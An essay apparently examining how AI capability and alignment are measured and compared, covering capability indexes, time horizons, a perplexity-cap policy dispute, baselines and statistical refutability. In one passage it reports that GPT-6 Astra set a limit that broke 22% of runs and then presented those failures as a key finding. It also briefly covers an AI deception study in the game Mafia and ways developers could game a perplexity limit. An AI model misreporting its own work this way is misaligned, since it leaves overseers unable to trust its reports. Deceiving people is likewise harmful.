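Most AI tests use questions rather than an opponent, and models eventually become able to answer nearly all of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on the exam benchmark MMLU rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knows the material can't be expected to score much above 93%. A chart of MMLU scores alone makes AI progress seem to have almost stopped.

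The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard. It comes from the research group Epoch AI and relies on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The data are the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores through the formula

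expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

This is Elo's formula with the benchmark as the opponent, except that each benchmark has its own slope, which sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27% and a model at 150 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.3, they should score 5% and 95%.

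The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that one can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, because overlapping results link all the benchmarks to a common scale. Epoch fixed the zero and the unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. When Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, the interval around the estimate ran from 151.5 to 158.4, so a gap of a point or two between leading models is weak evidence that their capabilities differ.

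Epoch uses the index to compare gains, and concludes that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. This conclusion depends on the curve in the formula, just as Loftus's conclusion about forgetting depended on the curve for memory. One could stretch the upper half of the scale for both models and benchmarks, and adjust the curves to compensate. The stretched scale would predict exactly the same test scores but show a different rate of progress.

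METR's time horizon is a second scale, built from different data, that measures AI against human working time. Epoch found that it also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024. Progress therefore sped up in 2024 on both scales, but its speed nearly doubled only on the first.

Evaluators could build an alignment index in the same way, but its points would be a different unit from those on the capability index. Even two versions of the capability index don't match. The AI developer Anthropic has its own version, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results link the two sets of tests. Alternatively, evaluators could add alignment tests to the capability index, but each model would then get a single number combining capability and alignment,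 which wouldn't show whether the two are diverging.

### Human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

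Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. People with relevant expertise do the tasks while METR times them, and each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time, *h* the model's horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, the model's log-odds of success are *b*(log *h* − log *t*). When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon is again a rating in which the task is the opponent, but it is measured in hours, which a layperson can understand.

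The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of about ten if it doubles every 3.6 months.

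Because the scale is in hours, predictions made on it can clearly fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, declared the forecast much too conservative with ten months of the year left. But METR's estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved so much of the test suite that few tasks were left to show where its limit was. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

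A task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard for an AI, and each doubling may not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A burst of progress on METR's chart could mean that the models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

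The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that all the measurements share cancels out of the trend, so the trend is easier to establish than the horizons themselves, whereas with noisy scores a difference in gains is harder to establish than a lead. If METR's testers were all half as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people timed the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks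 look too short and distort the trend.

A time horizon also needs tasks that someone can mark as done or not done. METR's update included some tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The claim that AI can do a week's work is therefore about work that people can check.

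### Money

Attack and defense in war also have no obvious common unit. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?*, proposed measuring both in money. They defined the balance as the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on forces. If it takes $3 billion to defeat a defense that cost $1 billion, the ratio is 3. If a new weapon lowers the ratio to 1.5, the balance has shifted toward offense, even though defense is still cheaper. Both amounts are in the same unit, which has a true zero, so money supports every kind of comparison in the earlier table except reach.

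Critics object that nobody can measure this ratio, because it concerns wars that mostly don't happen and varies with terrain, the attacker's aims and how much the defender has already spent. Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, so a failed invasion might reflect a bad general rather than a strong defense. They answered that military analysts already estimate whether a given force could carry out a given mission, and that measuring the balance takes the same kind of work. Their answer shows that analysts can produce a figure, but not that two analysts would produce the same one or that a war would prove either of them wrong.

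AI evaluators are better placed than military planners to measure the ratio between the costs of attack and defense, because they can stage the same attack on the same simulated network a thousand times and add up both sides' computing bills. A general fall in the price of computing would not affect the ratio, because it would reduce both bills by the same factor. Deciding what to include is difficult because an attacker needs only one success, while a defender must stop every attempt. The ratio therefore depends on how many attempts the defender has to withstand.

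### Counting the same item

When both quantities concern the same item, one can compare them by counting. In software security, for example, one can count flaws found and flaws fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an *Infosecurity Magazine* article from November 2026, reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% of the 5,083 flaws had been fixed.

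If the claim that AI has made finding flaws easier than fixing them is read as a claim about levels, no count could refute it, because a ledger of discovered flaws can never show more fixed than found. Delay alone also produces a gap. If maintainers fixed every flaw exactly 90 days after learning of it, and researchers found 1,000 a month, then after three months the ledger would show about 3,000 found and none fixed. A fairer test would follow each month's discoveries and measure the share that maintainers had fixed after 90 days. If that share rose as discoveries multiplied, it would count against the claim that fixing is falling behind.

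The other problem is that flaws differ in severity. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. If the same share applied to Anthropic's ledger, attackers would exploit about 70 of its 5,083 flaws. The 217 fixes could have covered any number of those 70, from none to all.

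### Rates and lags

Percentage growth can be compared without a shared unit, even between things as different as computing and electric light. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A single transformative technology that got cheaper faster would refute the title's claim, which makes it easier to refute than most claims without a stated margin. Its defenders could still argue about which technologies count as transformative.

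Holding the score fixed matters because otherwise a fall in price could just mean that buyers were getting a worse product. But the measured fall then depends on the score chosen. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The price fell 750-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is far above the general estimate.

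Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) concerns how far the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind the best AI models. The lag is the number of months between the date a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score and the date the open-weight model came out. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot released it on October 23 but didn't publish the weights until November 4, so the lag differs by 12 days depending on which date is used.

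Lags need only an ordinal scale, which is an advantage over gaps in points. But a lag depends on the test, because a model can be three months behind in coding and a year behind in something else. A lag can also grow while the gap in points shrinks. If the leaders gain 2 points a month and the followers are 10 points behind, the lag is 5 months. If the leaders then slow to 1 point a month and the gap narrows to 8 points and stays there, the lag will eventually grow to 8 months. Someone who says that open-weight models are catching up should state whether they mean the lag or the gap in points.

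### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the choice of scale became a policy question. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

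Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen in training and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model that always gave the right token a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

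OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The scale is therefore useful for ordering models, but a limit set at 0.70 would apply to abilities that are still unknown.

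Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It is blind to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by reward to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison that Kaplan drew between the losses of OpenAI's models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

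| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the strongest of the four models by loss, but o3's capability score is 12 points higher. Stretching either scale cannot reconcile these opposite orders. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

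Claims about the speed of progress depend on the same choice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The curve would support a claim that OpenAI's models barely improved in that time, but the capability scores would refute it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a loss curve misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

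Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1, so the second looks much better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, but not the differences between test passages. Kaplan noted that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights.

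Once a number becomes a limit, developers also have a reason to manipulate it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that assigns zero probability to every word containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Kaplan's remaining objection was that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

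The two sides are closer than this suggests. Pachocki had already named progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies as weaknesses, and had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws. Kaplan would measure capability after all training is complete, using something like the ECI, and would also track how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability score captures what loss misses, but unlike loss, it depends on which benchmarks go into it, and most of those in Anthropic's version are private.

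Both measures rank models against other models. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people. To measure that, someone would have to choose which people to compare with AI and score them on the same scale.

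## Choosing the baseline

A limit on how far AI may exceed people uses people as its baseline. Choosing a different baseline can reverse a comparison even if the scale stays the same.

Suppose a model takes two tests on unfamiliar tasks. In the capability test, it picks one of four answers to each question. In the conduct test, it either takes a forbidden shortcut or avoids it. It answers 60% of the questions correctly and avoids the shortcut in 80% of the cases.

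| Baseline (capability, alignment) | Capability | Alignment | What is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | Alignment |
| Chance (25%, 50%) | +35 | +30 | Capability |
| The same model in training conditions (75%, 90%) | −15 | −10 | Alignment |
| The previous model (45%, 70%) | +15 | +10 | Capability |
| People (70%, 95%) | −10 | −15 | Capability |

All the differences are correct and in percentage points. Someone who says that alignment lags behind capability could cite three rows, and an opponent could cite the other two.

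### Chance and training conditions

Subtracting the chance score removes the credit for guessing. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but not for conduct in open-ended work. A program that pressed random keys on a company's computers would finish almost no tasks, but it would also almost never commit fraud or mislead a customer. Chance performance is therefore close to 0% for task success and close to 100% for good conduct. A model with 40% task success and 94% good conduct would score about 40 points above chance on capability and about 6 points below chance on alignment. No model could do noticeably better than chance on conduct, so no result could count against the claim that alignment is behind capability. A fairer baseline would be an equally capable model without alignment training, because it would be able to do the harm.

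Claims about generalization use performance in training as the baseline, so the comparison should count only if each quantity reaches a minimum score there. If good conduct on the yes-or-no test falls from 52% in training to 51% outside it, while capability falls from 90% to 70%, alignment has lost 1 point and capability 20, but the model's conduct in training was already barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

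### The previous model

Developers often compare a new model with an older one. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra mostly against its predecessor, and Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 against OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies could report progress without showing which of the two new models was better.

Comparing an AI system with an earlier one shows how fast AI is improving, but it measures poorly how much remains to be done. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on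 15.8%. The rate rose about sixfold, but the professional still did better on about five projects in six.

The older model's score can also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 on Epoch's index, while Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave it 166, presumably because Epoch had re-estimated the scores with new results. This 2-point difference is as large as the lead Lee reported for GPT-6 Astra over Fable 5.1. The two scores used to measure a gain should come from the same edition of an index.

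### Human performance

Using a human baseline can remove the need for a shared unit between tests. If a model scores above people on one test and below them on another, that remains true under any rescaling that preserves the order of scores on each test.

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, made a comparison of this kind. They proposed that AI models are better at producing text and images than at understanding them, relative to people. If *g* is the score for generation and *u* the score for understanding on a task *t*, the hypothesis is that

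*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) implies *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε.

A person who writes as well as the model should understand more than the model does, by a margin ε. West and colleagues said ε should be reasonably large but gave no number.

One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets in two ways. The models either wrote an answer, which crowdworkers judged as correct or not, or had to choose the right answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. On 7, this was true of both models. When the wrong options were subtle, GPT-4's accuracy at choosing summaries of news articles fell from 100% to 19%, while people's accuracy stayed high.

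For images, whether generation or understanding came out ahead depended on the baseline. The image generator produced a correct picture less often than separate recognition models picked out the correct one, so understanding was ahead in raw scores. West and colleagues still counted the result in favour of their hypothesis, because they assumed that an average person could not produce images of such quality. They also assumed, without testing, that people can answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Both assumptions are plausible, but researchers can't find out that a human baseline differs from what they expected if nobody measures it.

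Those results describe the models of 2023. More recently, Epoch AI gave AI models tasks from its own work and graded them as it would grade its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the score is the share of an employee's grading criteria that the model's work meets, and that at 100% Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

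Epoch published results for newer models in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Fable. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This fits the idea that models are better at producing work than at judging it, though Epoch, unlike West and colleagues, did not test the two abilities side by side.

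Hong and colleagues point out that designers often calibrate benchmarks to earlier models instead of people, which may partly explain why the tie disappeared. Two models can outperform their predecessors by the same margin even when one falls further short of a good employee than the other. But the hand-graded test also used different tasks and graders, so we can't attribute all 17 points to the change of baseline.

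"Human performance" can refer to several baselines. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but not the standard that Epoch expects of employees. Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. That was sensible for a company looking for what AI still can't do, but if evaluators remove every task that AI masters, the claim that AI falls short of people on the remaining tasks will always be true.

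### When the baseline answers another question

Adding a human baseline can also change which claim a study tests. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) studies deception in Mafia, a game in which two players are secretly killers. Each day everyone talks and votes to remove a suspect, and each night the killers remove one of the others. The researchers ran 35 games among ten copies of GPT-4o and took 28 human games from an existing collection. A different model, GPT-4-Turbo, then read each transcript up to a given day, without being told the players' roles, and named two suspects.

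| | AI games | Human games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one killer named | 52.3% | 58.6% | 6.3 points |
| Expected from guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% | 2.5 points |
| Above chance | 14.5 points | 18.3 points | 3.8 points |

The AI killers were harder to spot, and Kao and colleagues concluded that language models deceive better than people in such games. Some of the difference arises because the human games had slightly fewer players on average, which made a random guess more likely to be right. The rest is weak evidence for that conclusion. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, the 6.3-point difference would be only about 0.9 standard errors from zero. The transcripts aren't independent, because most games appear several times, cut off at different days. On the fourth day, the detector named a killer more often in the AI games (78% of nine) than in the human ones (62.5%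 of eight).

The games differed in length as well as in who was lying. An average AI game contained roughly 30,000 words and an average human game about 430. Kao and colleagues doubt that length distorted the detector's results, since it did better when it was given more days of play. That shows that more text helped within each kind of game, but the 70-fold difference in length could still have affected the comparison between them.

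The study varied the deceiver, human or AI, and kept the detector fixed, so even a large and certain difference would not show that deception is easier than detection. A much better detector might have caught nearly all the killers in both sets of games, even if the AI killers were still slightly harder to catch. A test of deception against detection has to vary the detector too, or at least specify in advance what detection rate would count as keeping up.

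### Tests that react more strongly

Psychologists met a related problem when studying schizophrenia. Patients tended to do worse than other people on almost every task, so researchers looked for abilities in which patients were especially impaired. Chapman and Chapman (1973) showed that many of these special deficits could come from the tests. If two tests differ in reliability, meaning how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences instead of noise, the more reliable one will show a larger deficit in the less able group. *This Week's Citation Classic*, their 1984 look back at this work, adds that tests with the greatest reliability and spread tend to consist of items of middling difficulty. A surprisingly large number of published findings had turned out to be artifacts of this kind.

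The formula behind Epoch's index shows how this could happen with AI. A model might score 50% on both a capability test with a slope of 0.1 and an alignment test with a slope of 0.03. If a distribution shift then lowers both underlying qualities by 10 points, the capability score falls to 27% but the alignment score falls only to 43%. The two scores start level here, unlike in the earlier example, where good conduct started at 98% and task success at 50%. Converting them to log-odds still leaves unequal falls, of 1 for capability and 0.3 for alignment.

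Because the capability test is the steeper of the two, a shift that harms both qualities equally will seem to show that alignment generalizes further, which could support optimists. But if the next generation of models improves by 10 points on both qualities, the capability score will rise to 73% and the alignment score to 57%. That will seem to show that capability is pulling ahead, which could support pessimists.

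The Chapmans' remedy was to match the tests before comparing the groups. The two tests should have the same reliability, distribution of scores and distribution of item difficulty. Researchers should match them using only normal subjects' scores, since using the patients' scores to choose items could hide the difference the researchers are looking for. AI evaluators could similarly choose items using older models in ordinary conditions, and only then test new models or shift the conditions.

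Matching may require evaluators to use extreme temptations to get older models to misbehave in half of the cases. The result then describes conduct under extreme temptation instead of everyday conduct. How strongly a test discriminates is also difficult to measure. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power*, a later simulation study, examined the weaknesses of one measure that the Chapmans suggested.

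### What would have happened anyway

Some comparative claims also name a cause, such as "the new training method made alignment fall behind". Their baseline is what would have happened without the method, which nobody can observe directly. Economists often estimate such a baseline using difference-in-differences. They take a comparison group that did not get the treatment and assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, an assumption they call parallel trends.

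Suppose one family of models rises from an average alignment rating of 40 to 50 without a new method, while another family rises from 20 to 27 with it. If the second family would have gained the same 10 points without the method, it would have reached 30, so the method did harm. If it would have gained the same 25%, it would have reached only 25, so the method helped.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when this choice makes no difference. For parallel trends to hold on every scale that keeps the order (or reverses it), the share of outcomes below any given cutoff would have to change equally in both groups without the treatment. If *F* is that share, the condition for every cutoff *y* is

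*F*(treated, after, *y*) − *F*(treated, before, *y*) = *F*(comparison, after, *y*) − *F*(comparison, before, *y*).

They proved that this happens essentially only in three situations. Treatment may be as good as random, so that the groups have the same distribution of outcomes. The outcomes may not change over time. Or one part of the population may fit the first case and the rest the second. Roth, Sant'Anna, Bilinski and colleagues (2022) judge in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that these conditions are unlikely to hold in most settings where researchers use the method.

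Data can sometimes show that the condition fails. If the share of very bad answers drops from 30% to 10% in the comparison family, and the treated family started at only 15%, an equal change would put the treated family at −5%, which is impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna found such a contradiction in American wage data for 2007 to 2015, where equal changes implied a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour in the states that raised their minimum wage. They found no contradiction for 2010 to 2015, but that doesn't prove that the scale is irrelevant.

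Many AI tests have only two outcomes, pass and fail. For such tests, if trends are parallel under one way of scoring each outcome, they are parallel under any other, such as giving 3 points for a pass instead of 1. The theorem doesn't cover converting the average pass rate into log-odds, which can still change whether the trends are parallel.

A laboratory can train twenty copies of a model, choose ten at random for the new method, and use the other ten to estimate what would have happened without it. Because the choice is random, this baseline is valid on any scale. But researchers can't randomly assign whether a test measures capability or alignment, so anyone who claims that the two would have moved in parallel without some intervention has to justify the scale on which they would have done so. It isn't enough that they rose together in the past, because past trends can be parallel on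 several scales that give different predictions.

### Equal effort

The model in the opening example scored 15 points higher than its predecessor on capability and 10 points higher on alignment. Suppose its developer spent $90 million on capability and $10 million on alignment. Capability improved more in total, but alignment improved by 1 point per million dollars and capability by only a sixth of a point. These averages don't establish which is easier to improve, because the first improvements are often the cheapest. If the first $10 million spent on capability produced 12 of the 15 points, capability improved more than alignment for the same spending.

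Effort also matters when models are in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The 6.9-point lead probably understates the improvement, since the older model had almost twice as long.

"Alignment lags behind capability" could therefore mean any of the following.

| Version | What would count against it |
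|---|---|
| By default, with the effort that developers now make | Alignment keeps up with capability in the models they release |
| Per unit of work | The same money or researcher time improves alignment at least as much as capability |
| After a serious attempt | A serious attempt closes the gap |

The default version is the easiest to test because it needs only released models, but it is the least informative about how hard alignment is. A developer could refute it by moving half its staff to alignment, even if alignment were the much harder problem.

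The version about units of work is difficult because it needs a common scale for improvements as well as for effort, and because some work contributes to both capability and alignment. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and usually makes it behave more as users intend. The result could depend on whether one counts that work toward capability, toward alignment or half toward each.

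One success would refute the claim that alignment would lag even after a serious attempt. Failures support the claim only weakly, since a different method might have worked. The optimist's claim that alignment would keep up if people really tried is harder to refute, because its defenders can say after every failure that the attempt wasn't serious. Both sides should therefore agree, before the attempt begins, on the budget, deadline and minimum number of qualified staff that would make it serious.

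People arguing over generalization often don't specify how much effort they assume. Yudkowsky, for example, doesn't specify in his sentence how hard anyone has tried to make alignment generalize. OpenAI found that beneficial behaviour spread from one domain to others after deliberate training, so the result is better evidence about what a serious attempt could achieve than about what happens by default.

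### Fixing the baseline in advance

Anyone making a comparative claim should name the baseline before seeing the data. With five to choose from, as in the opening table, almost anyone can find one that gives the desired answer. The description should be specific enough for a stranger to reproduce the baseline. "Human performance" is too vague, but "the median score of 50 accountants with at least five years' experience, each given two hours" would do.

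It also helps to report a second baseline of a different kind, such as human performance alongside the previous model's. The conclusion is more robust if the two agree. When they disagree, as on the Remote Labor Index, readers learn that AI is improving quickly but still falls short of people. The author should say beforehand which baseline decides whether the claim has failed, because otherwise the claim can be called correct if either baseline supports it.

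Finally, the author should state which changes of baseline would make the claim a new one. Testing 500 accountants instead of 50 gives a better estimate of the same baseline, but replacing the accountants with students changes the claim. Suppose someone predicts that next year's models will improve on this year's more in capability than in alignment, and the opposite happens. They may reply that alignment is still further below human level than capability is. That could well be true, but it is a different claim because it compares models with humans instead of with this year's models, and the original prediction still failed.

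## Why a direction without a size is hard to refute

Someone who predicts that next year's models will improve more in capability than in alignment is plainly wrong if alignment gains 20 points and capability gains 5. If both gain about 12, it is much less clear whether the prediction was wrong. The forecaster can reply that capability did gain more, by a third of a point, and that the test was too coarse to show it. A larger test might rule out a lead of a third of a point but not a tenth, and an even larger one still could not rule out a hundredth.

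### What a test can guarantee

*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) works out which claims have this problem. It calls a claim verifiable if, for any chosen error rate, such as 5%, some testing procedure meets two conditions.

- If the claim is false, the chance that the procedure declares it true never exceeds the error rate, whatever the sample size.
- If the claim is true, the chance that the procedure declares it true approaches 100% as the sample grows.

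A claim is refutable if its denial can be verified. The verification procedure doesn't have to produce a result every time, and it can produce none until the data are strong enough.

Genin and Kelly give the example of a coin. The claim that its chance of landing heads is exactly 0.5 can be refuted. If the true chance is 0.6, or even 0.501, enough flips will show that the coin is biased, while the risk of wrongly rejecting a fair coin stays within a chosen error rate. But the claim can't be verified, because a coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + 1/2²⁰, or about 0.500001, behaves almost exactly like a fair one. For any number of flips, some biased coin is so close to fair that a procedure likely to declare a fair coin fair would be about as likely to wrongly declare the biased one fair.

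Their Theorem 4.1 shows that, in general, a claim is verifiable exactly when it is open, which means that whenever it is true, it stays true under every sufficiently small change in the probabilities. "Heads is more likely than tails" is open, because if it is true with a 0.51 chance of heads, it is still true at 0.505. "The coin is exactly fair" is not open, because any change in the chance of heads makes it false. A claim is refutable when its denial is verifiable, so the refutable claims are the closed ones, meaning those whose denials are open. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, along with some technical conditions that coin flips and success rates meet. It also shows that tolerating more errors doesn't make more claims verifiable, so a claim that can't be verified at an error rate of 5% can't be verified at 40% either.

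The theorem applies directly to a comparison of two success rates. If A succeeds 52% of the time and B 50%, A stays ahead as long as each rate changes by less than a percentage point. "A exceeds B" is therefore open and verifiable. It isn't refutable, because a tie is arbitrarily close to cases in which A has a tiny lead. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 trials on each side, and their procedure returns "A has no advantage" 90% of the time when both true rates are 50%. If A's true rate is instead 50.01%, A does have an advantage, but the chance of any verdict based on those trials changes by less than half a percentage point, so the procedure would still reject the true claim at least 89.5% of the time. More trials would solve the problem for a rate of 50.01%, but it would recur for a smaller lead, such as a rate of 50.0001%.

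The claim "A exceeds B by at least 5 points," by contrast, is refutable because its denial is open. The denial is that A's lead is smaller than 5 points, and if the lead is really 4.9, a small enough change leaves it below 5.

| Claim | Verifiable | Refutable |
|---|---|---|
| A exceeds B | Yes | No |
| A does not exceed B | No | Yes |
| A and B are exactly equal | No | Yes |
| A exceeds B by at least 5 points | No | Yes |
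| A exceeds B by more than 5 points | Yes | No |

The distinction between the last two rows doesn't matter in practice, because "at least 5" and "more than 5" differ only if the lead is exactly 5 points. Replacing one phrase with the other doesn't make a claim scientific, but including a margin makes the claim easier to test. Without a margin, the boundary between true and false is a tie, and the opponent often believes the result is a tie or close to it. With a margin of 5 points, a tie is 5 points away from the boundary, and ordinary data can tell the two apart.

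The theorem is also about guarantees that hold in every case where the claim is false. "A exceeds B" fails to be refutable only because A and B might be exactly tied. If B is really 10 points ahead, a modest amount of data will show it. If we assume that exact ties never happen, the denial of "A exceeds B" is "B exceeds A", which is open, so both claims become verifiable and refutable. But B's lead could still be arbitrarily small, so nobody can say in advance how many trials would be enough.

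### How many trials a small difference takes

For a difference *d* between two success rates near 50%, the number of trials needed on each side is roughly

*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 3.9 / *d*².

Here 0.25 is the variance of a single pass-or-fail trial, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Because *d* is squared, detecting a difference one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many trials.

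| True difference | Trials per side |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
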